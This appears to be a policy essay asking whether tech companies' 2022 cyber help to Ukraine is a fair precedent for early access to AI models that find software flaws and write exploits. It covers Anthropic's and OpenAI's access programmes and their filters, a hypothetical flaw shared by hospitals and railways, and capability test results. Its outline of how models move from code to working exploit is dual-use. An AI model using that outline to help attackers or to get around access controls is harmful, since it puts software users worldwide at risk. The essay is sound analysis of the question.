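# Limits of Wartime Protective Services as a Precedent for Early AI Cyber Access

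## Background: wartime cyber help and early access to AI that finds software flaws

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American technology companies helped keep Ukraine's networks running. They blocked destructive software, moved government data to safety and hunted for intruders, mostly by their own choice. Four years later, AI developers face a choice that looks similar. Their newest models can find software flaws and write code to exploit them, and the developers decide who gets access first.

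Suppose a state under attack asks one of these developers for early access to such a model. Someone at the company objects that a tool that finds software flaws can also be used to break into systems. Someone else answers that Microsoft, Google and others gave Ukraine comparable help.

The scene is partly real. On 23 September 2026 OpenAI offered the Ukrainian government access to Daybreak, a programme that gives approved defenders AI tools for finding flaws and for developing and testing fixes. Its stated purpose is to protect civilian infrastructure. *'Ukraine is already on the front line'* (Stan, 2026) cites a BBC report that the access is free and includes the model GPT-5.6 Sol. InternetUA's *OpenAI надасть Україні систему Daybreak* (2026) reports that Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, linked the offer to the earlier help. He said that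 big technology companies have long supported Ukraine, partly from altruism and partly for the data and intelligence they get from it.

### Terms

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone make the software do something its owner did not intend. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes one that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and common in firewalls. The 27-year-old flaw let an attacker remotely crash any OpenBSD machine just by connecting to it.

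An exploit is working code, or a set of steps, that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. Developing one is a separate task from finding the flaw, and it has usually taken experts a lot of time. Mythos Preview chained together several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, so that someone with an ordinary user account could take complete control of the machine. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that only 5 to 6 percent of discovered vulnerabilities have ever been exploited, and argues that Mythos stands out less for finding flaws than for exploiting them without human help.

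A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. OpenBSD's maintainers have patched the old vulnerability, but a firewall running OpenBSD still has it until someone installs the patch. A gap of weeks or months between a patch's release and its installation is normal.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developer does not yet know about, so no patch for it exists. A flaw in a ministry's mail server is a zero-day if the server's maker doesn't know about it, whether or not intruders are using it to read the ministry's mail. In April Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities", but that number doesn't show how many of them attackers already knew about.

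A DDoS attack floods a site with traffic from many machines so that real users cannot reach it. For example, thousands of hijacked home routers might all request a bank's login page at once. The attack doesn't rely on a flaw in the bank's software, so patching does little to stop it, and somebody has to filter the traffic instead.

Hosted access means using a model that runs on servers its developer controls, so the developer can monitor the use and cut it off. A self-hosted model runs on the user's own servers, where the developer can do neither. Ukraine has an example of each. The AI assistant in Diia, the government's app for public services, sends its queries to Gemini, which Google hosts. The ministry is also building its own model with the telephone company Kyivstar, based on Gemma, a Google model that others can download and run. *Ukraine to pick AI models operated without provider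 control, official says* (Marchandon and Lo Nostro, 2026) reports that the government prefers self-hosting and calls Gemini an "interim" solution, because it does not want to depend on systems that a provider can restrict or switch off. The main models of Anthropic and OpenAI are available only through hosted access, so a state may want help from these companies but object to the control they keep.

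### What companies did for Ukraine in 2022

Hours before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Microsoft's threat-intelligence staff found Foxblade, a wiper (a program that erases data on the machines it reaches) aimed at Ukrainian ministries and financial institutions. *Private-Sector Cyber Defense in Armed Conflict* (Pell, 2022) recounts how the company updated its virus detection to block the program and contacted the White House, which helped it warn other countries. Days earlier, Ukraine had changed a law that kept government data out of public clouds, and Microsoft and other companies now helped move the central government's most important data and operations there. Amazon, Cloudflare and Google also took part, and together the companies supplied cloud hosting, automatic protection for large networks, closer protection for people at high risk, and fresh threat intelligence. This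 report calls such work protective service, meaning help that a company runs itself to keep a client's systems working or intruders out. The effect of this help is less well established than what the companies did. Much of what the public knows about it comes from Microsoft, and a dozen specialists criticised the company's June 2022 report for offering too little evidence.

### Project Glasswing and its successors

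Early access means letting chosen organisations use a model before it, or anything equally capable, is generally available. Anthropic began the best-known early-access programme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026, with a model that it did not plan to release. The twelve named launch partners were Anthropic itself, Apple, the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model, to scan their own code and the open-source code they rely on. Anthropic promised participants credits worth as much as $100 million for using the model, and said it would donate $4 million to groups that work on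 open-source security. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it generated.

The company limited access because of what else the model could do. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, quotes the company's warning that such capabilities would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". Glasswing was meant to give chosen defenders a head start, with a capability that attackers still lacked.

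Governments were slow to get access to Mythos Preview. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported in April that the National Security Agency had the model but CISA, which defends American civilian networks, did not. Foreign governments had very little access that spring, and the Trump administration reportedly opposed a plan to give access to another 70 organisations. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that they are in more than 15 countries and in sectors such as power, water, healthcare and communications, and that each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic chose them based on how much harm a successful attack on their code could do, and estimated that for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands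 Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

Later that month, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its strongest models, which strengthened Ukraine's preference for self-hosting. By late August, the company was widening access again. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes new ways to access the successor model, Mythos 5, through security companies' products, and a $35 million fund of credits for open-source developers.

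Glasswing no longer stands on its own. On 6 October Anthropic folded it into an enlarged Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms as they stood in early December:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
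| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 |

Glasswing's members move to the third tier, where Anthropic reviews every applicant together with the US government. A foreign government's own testing team would seem to fit the second tier, which lists "a government red team" as one kind of applicant. All tiers prohibit denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage. By default, members may work only on their own systems and need separate approval to work on behalf of clients. Most must let Anthropic keep records of their use so that it can look for misuse. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

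The October change also altered what "early" means. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that Anthropic now sells capable models to the general public, but with filters that block most security work. Approved users get Mythos models and looser filters. The company therefore withholds from everyone else both a model and the use of abilities that a public model already has.

A further programme for operators of critical infrastructure and open-source projects followed two days later. It includes on-site engineers and free scans. One reason Anthropic (2026) gave for it was that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, despite the flaws its partners had found.

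### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI took a different view of who should choose, saying in a blog post quoted by CyberScoop that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in early 2026, around the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had trained to refuse plainly malicious requests and whose use it monitored automatically. Those safeguards also hindered legitimate security work, so the company offered to relax them for people whose identity and purpose it could check.

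In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a working exploit for a publicly known flaw, to check that a fix holds. The ordinary GPT-5.5 may refuse, or flag the conversation as a possible cybersecurity risk and point the user to the programme. An attacker looking for machines without the fix could send the same request.

In April OpenAI's cyber access programme grew from a limited group to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*. The most trusted could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which had fewer restrictions on security tasks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with the roughly 40 organisations that then had access to Mythos Preview. Daybreak followed in May, and its two current tiers, Blue and Red, date from 10 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI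 expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). By 3 September thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak. These include defence and law enforcement organisations, according to *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), in which OpenAI also commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, with priority for American operators of essential services.

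Trusted Access is now called Daybreak. Under the terms at the end of November, Blue access makes several general models less likely to refuse everyday defensive work, and individuals may apply for it. Red access is for approved organisations that do advanced security testing or vulnerability research. It includes the specialised model GPT-5.6 Cyber and relaxes refusals on the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. The strongest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval. Governments have their own application form. OpenAI limits this kind of access to internal work on systems that the user owns or has permission to test, and no purchase or contract guarantees it. Security companies that want to build the models into what they sell must go through a separate partner programme.

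A state that asks for help today therefore goes through an application procedure with tiers and conditions, whereas Ukraine in 2022 dealt with companies that were improvising. The new help is more orderly, but whether it is the same kind of help remains an open question.

### What an argument from precedent needs

In the imagined conversation, the reply is that early access to AI is acceptable because it is like the help given in 2022, which was acceptable. That precedent carries over only if the two cases share the features that made the 2022 help acceptable. Microsoft's blocking of the Foxblade wiper seems to have been acceptable because it prevented damage and gave Ukraine nothing it could use to harm anyone else. The two cases are alike in other ways, since the suppliers are large American companies, the purpose is defence, and in OpenAI's offer the recipient is also the same, but these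 similarities don't explain why blocking Foxblade was acceptable.

A mismatch would not show that early access is wrong. OpenAI's offer to Ukraine may still be a good idea, and someone could defend it by pointing to the attacks on Ukrainian hospitals and power companies without mentioning 2022. But a mismatch would mean that no one could justify the offer just by citing the help given in 2022.

Six features matter most for the comparison:

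1. What the recipient holds. A ministry whose data sits in Microsoft's cloud has a working service. A team with Mythos or GPT-5.6 Cyber has a tool that it directs itself, and it keeps whatever the tool finds.
2. Use for attack. Help is dual use if it serves both defence and attack without any change to the thing itself. Anthropic calls cybersecurity as a whole "inherently dual use", which may be too sweeping for a traffic filter.
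3. Control after the grant. The supplier may be able to watch the help in use, narrow it or end it. Ending it is withdrawal, whether the company chooses it or a government orders it, and some of what the recipient gained may survive it.
4. Copying. A model can leak through theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or through distillation, in which someone trains another model on its outputs. A written description of a flaw is easier still to pass on.
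5. Effects on others. Ukraine's ministries run much the same software as everybody else, so a flaw that one user finds is a flaw for all of them, including countries that no developer has let in.
6. The company's reasons. MacColl's mixture of altruism and useful data may or may not describe an AI developer in 2026. Motives bear less on whether the help is dangerous than on who gets it and how long it lasts.

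These features depend on one another. Copying matters little if the thing copied cannot hurt anyone. A supplier's power to cut off a service is mostly a worry for the client, but if the service can also be used as a weapon, that power protects other people too. Much therefore depends on the second feature, whether the help can be used to attack. The first feature, what the recipient holds, largely determines the second, because a recipient can only attack with what it has.

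## How the protective services in Ukraine worked

The companies filtered traffic, hosted Ukraine's records abroad and hunted for malware (hostile software). They nearly always ran the systems themselves and gave the client the results, so very little of the help could have hurt anyone. There were exceptions, mostly involving information.

### Filtering floods of traffic

A company can defend a site against a DDoS attack by putting servers with far more capacity in front of it. The owner changes the site's entry in the domain name system, the internet's address book, so that visitors connect to the company's servers first. Those servers discard requests that look like part of an attack and pass the rest on to the site.

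Google (2022) described its service, Project Shield, as a way to absorb bad traffic on behalf of smaller websites. By 1 March it was protecting more than 150 Ukrainian sites, many of them news organisations. On 4 March, while the foreign and interior ministries were under attack, Google opened the service to Ukrainian government sites and embassies.

Cloudflare, which sells this kind of protection, gave its services free to Ukrainian government bodies and telecom companies. It also sped up admission to Project Galileo, its free programme for organisations at risk. By 7 March it was helping more than sixty organisations in Ukraine and the region, about a quarter of which had joined during the crisis.

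The client changed its site's address record so that traffic passed through the company's filter, and the site stayed online. The client never held a copy of the filter, and a copy would have been of little use for attacks because a filter acts only on traffic addressed to the site behind it. A ministry could not have used Project Shield to flood a server in Moscow. A filter can protect the wrong people, since it works for a site that recruits hackers as well as for one that lists evacuation routes, but the company decides whom to protect. *Project Shield makes it easier to sign up* (Howard, 2025) still described the service as open only to eligible groups, including news publishers and human rights defenders.

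### Keys on servers that troops might seize

Most web traffic is encrypted, so a company that filters a site's traffic usually has to hold the site's private key, the secret number with which the site proves its identity to a visitor's browser. Someone who steals the key can pose as the site. According to *Moving secrets from a war zone* (2022), whoever takes over a data centre may be able to obtain the keys on its servers. Cloudflare had kept equipment in a Kyiv data centre since 2016, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Cloudflare removes customer cryptographic material from servers in Ukraine*. In late February 2022, Russian troops were advancing on the city.

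The fullest account of Cloudflare's actions is *Steps we've taken around Cloudflare's services in Ukraine, Belarus, and Russia*, by its chief executive, Matthew Prince. Cloudflare moved its customers' keys out of its data centres in all three countries. The servers there kept working through Keyless SSL, in which the step that needs the private key takes place in a secure data centre elsewhere. Cloudflare also set the machines to disable themselves if they lost power or their internet connection. Their disks held only encrypted data, with the keys to it kept off site, and a disabled machine would not restart until someone entered a key specific to it.

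So Cloudflare planned for the possible loss of its servers and set them up so that Russian forces would gain very little by seizing them. It could do this on its own because it ran the servers. Kyiv did not fall, so a seizure never tested the arrangement there, but the worry was realistic. Russian forces seized data centres and network equipment in occupied Kherson, according to *Ukraine's Cyber Defence Evolution* (2026), a policy brief from NATO CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Tallinn.

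### Moving the state's records abroad

Filters cannot protect servers from missiles. Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022) reports that a week before the invasion, the Ukrainian government still ran entirely on servers in its own buildings. Parliament lifted the ban on public clouds only then, on 17 February.

On the day of the invasion, Liam Maxwell, who heads Amazon's cloud work with governments, had lunch with Ukraine's ambassador in London, and they handwrote a list of the most important records. It included the population register, land ownership, tax payments, bank records, education registries and anti-corruption databases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022). Amazon then flew suitcase-sized storage units called Snowballs from Dublin to Kraków, and Ukrainians took them over the border. The units were in Ukraine within three days of the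 lunch, according to Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine's data to preserve its present and build its future*.

A Snowball holds up to 80 terabytes of encrypted data. Engineers copied records from the ministries' servers, sent much of the data to Amazon's cloud over secure networks, and shipped the loaded units out of the country. Maxwell described a tense moment at the baggage carousel, which suggests that some units travelled as airline baggage. By the fourth month of the war, Amazon had moved more than 10 petabytes, enough to fill 125 Snowballs. PrivatBank, which serves about 40 percent of the population, moved 270 applications and 4 petabytes of client data off 3,500 servers in less than 45 days. Amazon estimated that its whole Ukraine effort had cost about $75 million by December.

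Microsoft did similar work on a similar scale over ten weeks, involving more than 90 digital officers across the Ukrainian government. It committed $107 million in free technology services, which reached 20 ministries and more than 100 state agencies and state-owned companies.

The services received a copy of the state's records and kept those records usable. A student who had fled to Poland could still prove what she had studied, and the owner of a flat in an occupied town could still prove that it was his.

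Cloud hosting is less purely defensive than filtering, because a ministry can run its own programs on a rented server, including, in principle, programs that attack someone else's network. This adds little to what a government can already do, since almost anyone can rent a server. More importantly, defensive help can also support the military. Microsoft credits the move to the cloud with sustaining Ukraine's military operations as well as its civil ones.

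### Hunting intruders and blocking malware

Threat hunting means searching networks for intruders who are already inside or are trying to get in. Microsoft searches the data that devices and cloud services send back to it, which it counted at 24 trillion signals a day in 2022. If an unfamiliar program starts overwriting disks in one ministry, Microsoft's analysts may see it in that data. They analyse the program and write a signature, a pattern that antivirus software can use to recognise it. Then they send the signature over the internet to machines running Defender, Microsoft's antivirus product.

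Microsoft had a signature for the Foxblade wiper in less than three hours, according to its *Digital technology and the war in Ukraine* (2022). This was too late for some systems, because the signature could help only machines that Foxblade had not yet reached. Microsoft's *An overview of Russia's cyberattack activity in Ukraine* (April 2022) reports that the wiper hit roughly 300 systems in more than a dozen organisations.

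Microsoft also changed settings on Ukrainian machines remotely. Defender has a feature called controlled folder access, which stops untrusted programs from altering files in protected folders and so limits what a wiper can destroy. It is off by default. Normally an organisation's own administrators would have to switch it on across their devices, which in a war zone was slow and possibly dangerous. The Ukrainian government therefore used special legal measures to give Microsoft permission, and Microsoft switched the feature on throughout the government and across the country.

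A closer partnership formed in April 2022, when the Slovak security firm ESET helped CERT-UA, the government's computer emergency team, with an attack on an energy company. The attackers were almost certainly Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence. ESET's *Industroyer2* (2022) reports that they had planted a program that communicates with equipment in electrical substations and scheduled it to cut power to a region at 16:10 UTC on 8 April. A wiper would erase the traces ten minutes later. Other wipers, timed for 14:58, would keep the company's staff from regaining control. CERT-UA supplied samples of the malware, ESET analysed them, and both published what they found. The attackers had been inside the company's network since February at the latest, but according to The Record's *Researchers find new malware variant after stopping attack on Ukrainian energy provider*, CERT-UA said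 it had so far prevented them from carrying out the plan.

The American security firm Mandiant, which Google bought later that year, worked even more directly with its clients. Google's *Fog of war* lists the kinds of direct help Mandiant gave the government and operators of critical infrastructure. These included compromise assessments, which search a network for signs that someone has already broken in, and incident response, in which specialists remove the intruder and repair the damage.

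A client of these services ended up with cleaner networks and machines that could detect more malware. A malware signature only identifies a program, so it is useless for attack. Some of the hunters' knowledge, which could be useful for attack, also reached the client.

### What the help taught the recipient

The clearest exception to the defensive pattern was Microsoft's scanning of Ukrainian government systems. Microsoft used technology from RiskIQ, a company it had bought, to map the systems as they appeared from the internet and identify those that lacked patches for known vulnerabilities. It gave the results to Ukrainian officials free of charge so that they knew what to fix first. A Russian intruder who obtained the same results could have used them to find where to break in.

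The scans exposed only weaknesses in Ukraine's own systems, though, and only ones for which a patch already existed. The same technique would work as well on a Russian ministry, because it works from outside and needs no cooperation from the organisation being scanned. But Microsoft did the scanning and gave Ukraine findings about Ukrainian systems. If it had given Ukraine a scanner with no limits on its use, Ukraine could have used it on others.

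Threat intelligence, meaning information about attackers and their methods, is harder to confine. Microsoft sent it to Ukrainian officials about attacks on a range of targets, including military institutions and manufacturers (Microsoft's wording doesn't specify what they made). Someone who learns how an intruder works can copy the methods or look for ways to strike back, though how much they can do depends on how detailed the information is. ESET helped by explaining Industroyer2, a weapon that came from the attackers. Its public analysis is thorough but would not equip a reader to cut power to a city. ESET published a description and digital fingerprints of the files, and redacted the addresses of the eight devices that the program was set to contact. Those addresses were built into the program, so anyone wanting to use it elsewhere would have had to rebuild it for the new target.

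Hunting can also reveal previously unknown flaws. Microsoft predicted in April 2022 that as defenders in Ukraine found and fixed such flaws, attackers elsewhere would study the patches and target unpatched machines.

Some of the help was meant to stay with Ukraine. Beecroft (2022), in *Evaluating the International Support to Ukrainian Cyber Defense*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, sorts the assistance from companies and governments into six kinds:

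- security staff sent to Ukraine or its neighbours
- network defence from abroad
- threat intelligence
- training and institution-building
- hardware and technical hardening, including SpaceX's Starlink satellite terminals
- cloud migration

Training is the only one of these services that leaves people with a general skill. Someone who has learnt to find intruders has also learnt something about how to break in. However, the commercial training that Beecroft mentions was Amazon's, and it taught people to use Amazon's cloud.

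### How much the help achieved

How the protective services worked is clearer than how much difference they made. The precedent depends only partly on their effect. Even if the services achieved little, they still gave Ukraine almost nothing it could use to attack. But in that case, they could not be cited as a success to justify other kinds of help.

Russia launched many cyberattacks on Ukraine, and some succeeded. Ukraine's cyber agency counted about 800 attacks up to the end of March 2022 and more than 1,500 in the first six months. Between 23 February and 8 April, Microsoft saw nearly 40 destructive attacks that permanently erased files on hundreds of systems. About an hour before Russian troops crossed the border, hackers disrupted the satellite network of the American company Viasat, which CSIS's *Cyber War and Ukraine* calls Russia's most significant success in cyberspace up to then.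 Later that year a cyberattack caused a power cut, the third in Ukraine to be caused this way. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that, according to Mandiant's researchers and Ukrainian officials, dozens of attempts failed for every breach of critical infrastructure.

Still, most analysts agree that the attacks did little for Russia's campaign, though they disagree about why. In April, Microsoft wrote that it could not evaluate the strategic impact of the attacks, but in June it wrote that the defences had proven stronger than the offence. Specialists criticised the June report for its thin evidence.

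Beecroft's study is more careful. He interviewed ten people from Microsoft, Google, Cloudflare, the British arms company BAE Systems, Britain's Foreign Office and Ukraine's cyber agency. They could describe the work from inside, but all of them belonged to organisations that had given or received the help, and Beecroft warns that his analysis leans towards what such people are willing to discuss. He reports that Ukrainian officials considered the assistance vital because it let them respond to incidents at a scale they could not have managed alone. His source for this is an interview with one official, Oleksandr Potii, then the agency's deputy chairman. Beecroft also notes that nobody, including the largest companies, had a complete picture of the attacks, that successful spying might have gone unnoticed, and that Russia might need many more months to prepare something worse.

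For its brief, NATO CCDCOE in Tallinn surveyed and interviewed 39 people from 21 Ukrainian organisations in government, the military, business and civil society between August and October 2025. An overwhelming majority said that international partnerships had significantly improved their cyber defence. They valued the technology, the training and the insight into Russian tactics they gained from shared intelligence. Over 85 percent of the organisations, or at least 18 of the 21, relied heavily on American suppliers. The centre acknowledges that the sample is small and may not represent the whole field. It kept the respondents anonymous for security reasons and does not explain how it chose them.

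These answers are good evidence that Ukrainian defenders value the help, but weaker evidence of what it achieved in 2022. The question about partnerships covered support from governments, such as those of Estonia and Poland, as well as from companies. An organisation that moved its records to Amazon while under attack would also still depend on Amazon three years later, even if the move had stopped no attacks. Several engineers said that changing supplier would mean rebuilding all their systems. Respondents mostly thought the help was worth this dependence. One government official said that the danger of losing data to the fighting far outweighed the danger of keeping it abroad.

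Russia's poor results have many other explanations. One is that Ukraine had been under attack since 2014. Chatham House's *Russian cyber and information warfare in practice* (2023) is among the studies that stress this, and it describes Ukraine's cyber defences in 2014 as threadbare and compromised. Ukraine then had eight years to study Russia's methods and build better defences.

Chatham House, citing Google, reports that Russia expected a short war and did not prepare its hackers for a long one. The timing of the attacks fits this. Mandiant saw more destructive attacks in the first four months of 2022 than in the previous eight years, but they peaked around the invasion and then became slower and less coordinated. Microsoft counted 37 destructive incidents, 22 of them in the first week. Bateman (2022), in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, concludes that Russia could keep up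 a militarily useful pace for weeks at most, and that it made matters worse by continuing to hack targets worldwide. Another Carnegie report, summarised in ThePrint's *Russia's cyber war machine in Ukraine hasn't lived up to Western hype*, blames a young cyber command whose parts worked in isolation.

Better hackers might not have helped Russia much. Viktor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, acknowledged that destructive cyberattacks matter less in a war with so much physical violence. RUSI's *All Quiet on the Cyber Front?*, which reports his view, nevertheless calls private companies' support a vital part of Ukraine's defence. *Cyber Operations in Russia's War against Ukraine* (Schulze and Kerttunen, 2023) adds that cyberattacks are hard to combine with conventional ones because their effects are uncertain and malware takes time to develop. Russia may also have avoided disrupting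 some networks so that it could spy on them.

A few people doubted that Russia's cyber operations had failed. In April 2022 two NATO intelligence officials, David Cattler and Daniel Black, called them Russia's biggest military success of the war so far. By March 2023 Black was working for Mandiant, and Sivesind (2023) quotes a paper in which he wrote that the story had been defence, not offence. Both views may have been fair when he wrote them, though by the time of the second his employer was one of the defenders. More than a year and a half into the war, CNA (2023), an American defence research organisation, found that experts still had no clear consensus on how to read the evidence.

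Ukraine's preparation and the companies' help are hard to credit separately, partly because they overlapped. Foreign governments and security companies had spent years supporting Ukraine's preparation. In one British programme, the Foreign Office paid security firms to carry out tasks that Ukrainian agencies set. At the energy company, the defence needed both CERT-UA's samples and ESET's analysis.

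The drop in attacks after the first weeks is also ambiguous. Attackers may have used up their prepared break-ins, or defenders may have kept finding them, and a public count of incidents would look the same either way. The closest thing to a comparison is a remark in Microsoft's April report that customers with intrusion-detection software were able to remove intruders before a destructive attack began. Microsoft sells such software and gives no figures for customers without it.

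Bateman counts the exceptional defence by Ukraine and its partners among the three most important reasons Russia's cyberattacks did little to help its army, along with Russia's limited cyber capacity and the weakness of its other institutions. But he thinks that reversing several causes at once might not have made the attacks much more useful. If so, the war could have gone much the same way without foreign help, even if that help was excellent. He also warns that technology companies have a commercial reason to present their help as decisive, and that Kyiv has a reason to keep its partners encouraged.

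Claims about single incidents are better supported than claims about the whole war. It is reasonable to credit CERT-UA and ESET with keeping the power on in April 2022, and the Snowballs with getting copies of the land register out of reach of missiles. The record of single incidents still has gaps. An early Russian missile strike hit a government data centre, and Microsoft names the move to the cloud as one reason such strikes did limited harm. But the move took ten weeks, and Microsoft does not say how much of that centre's data had been moved before the strike.

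## How an AI system that finds flaws for defence can serve attack

In 2022 the companies mostly kept the tools and gave Ukraine the results. A recipient with early access to a model like Mythos directs the tool, and the results describe ways to break into software. Almost everything a defender learns this way would be just as useful to an attacker.

### From code to exploit

Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview specifically to break into software. The skill came from better reasoning about code and a greater ability to work alone, according to Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, a study of Project Glasswing. A user gives the model a short instruction and access to a program, and the model works through roughly five stages:

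1. It reads the code, looking for places where the program relies on something that may not always be true. A hospital's booking system might assume, for instance, that nobody's name is longer than 100 letters.
2. It guesses how the program could fail there. A longer name might overwrite whatever the program keeps in the next piece of memory.
3. It tests the guess by running the program with a longer name.
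4. It confirms the flaw by checking that the failure happens again and has the suspected cause.
5. It writes a report on where the flaw is, what triggers it and how much damage it could do. The report may include a working exploit.

A skilled researcher used to need weeks for this.

Writing the exploit is often the hardest part of turning a flaw into an attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a crash shows that a flaw is real, but not that an attacker could do harm with it. To get from a crash to control of the program, someone has to turn the flaw into small, dependable abilities, such as reading memory the program should keep private, and then combine them.

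A working exploit in a bug report is more useful to attackers than to defenders. Attackers need the exploit to use the flaw, but defenders can often write a patch without it, because they mainly need to know where the code goes wrong and why. Exploits still help defenders decide what to fix first, since the maintainers of a popular program may get more bug reports than they can handle, and a working exploit shows them which ones are urgent. It also lets them check that a patch works.

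Defenders and attackers need the same work from an AI system that finds flaws, and differ only in what they do with its report. A defender sends the report to the software's maker, which writes a patch for users to install. An attacker tells nobody, because a patch would make the exploit useless on any machine that installed it, and runs the exploit against someone else's systems.

Anthropic tries to separate defenders from attackers earlier, when they search for flaws. Its public model Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code, the form in which programmers write software, but blocks searches of compiled programs, the form in which companies usually ship it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that searching compiled programs is more often an attacker's technique, since attackers may not have the source code. This is a reasonable guess about who is asking, but it works less well for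 open-source software, whose code attackers can read as easily as defenders can. It can also block a ministry that wants to check a program it bought in compiled form. Whoever finds a flaw can use it for defence or attack, whichever form of the program they searched.

### One flaw in hospitals and railways

Suppose a country at war has early access to a model for defensive work. Its health ministry's security team uses the model to examine an open-source database program that the country's hospitals use for patient records. The model finds a flaw that lets anyone who can connect to the database run commands on the machine that hosts it. The enemy's railways use the same program for their timetables, and ports and clinics in a dozen neutral countries use it too.

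The example is invented, but Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, describes a real flaw of this kind in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's model found the flaw in a widely used open-source database, including the latest release, and wrote an exploit for it.

The ministry's report identifies the program, the affected versions and the faulty code, but doesn't mention hospitals or railways. A military hacking unit could use the same report to stop trains that a hospital administrator could use to work out which machines need protection. The exploit that proves the danger to the hospitals would also work against a railway server with the same version and settings, with little more than a change of address.

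Microsoft's scans in 2022 mainly exposed weaknesses in Ukraine's own machines. The ministry's report describes flaws in a program, so it applies wherever that program runs.

If the team reports the flaw to the maintainers, the hospitals can install a patch, but so can the railways. If it keeps the flaw secret, the hospitals remain exposed to anyone else who finds it. Because the program is open-source, the team could instead quietly repair the hospitals' copies and pass the exploit to the army. The hospitals would be safer, as the ministry promised when it applied for access, and the country would have a new weapon, but the neutral ports and clinics would still have the flaw.

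A country at peace could do the same, but a country at war has more reason to. A ministry with access wouldn't necessarily do it. But even if the ministry sincerely looked for the flaw for defensive reasons, someone else in the same government may decide how to use it.

### How well the models do the work

The example matters because the models are good at finding flaws and writing exploits, though many of the tests of these skills leave out difficulties a real attacker would face.

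The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

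The institute also tested models on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps from first exploration to full control. It estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Mythos Preview started with access to the network and instructions to attack it. The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but the institute could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed at a second simulation, of an industrial site. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the company network simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the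 industrial site simulation in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

*ExploitBench* (2026), by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University, measures exploit writing more directly. It uses 41 already patched flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the programs in web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. V8's own defences are on. The model can reach up to 16 stages, from triggering the flaw to running arbitrary code inside V8, which in a browser is roughly like taking over one tab.

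Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 stages, and 9.90 when the test software prompted it to keep going. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 4.30 without the prompting and 5.51 with it, according to The Decoder. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview ran its own code by exploiting 21 of the 41 flaws.

Giving the model the patch makes the test easier, but not unrealistic, because real attackers also study new patches, as Microsoft warned in 2022.

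The spring results suggest that Mythos Preview stood out at writing exploits. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that the best models were already close to the maximum score on many older tests, which hid how far ahead Mythos Preview was. In *ExploitGym* (2026), a larger test with 898 real flaws, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the flaws and Opus 4.6 exploited 15, with a two-hour limit and some of the software's defences off. In June, however, more than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the US government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They were arguing against restrictions on the models, and many of them said they regularly used other models for security work.

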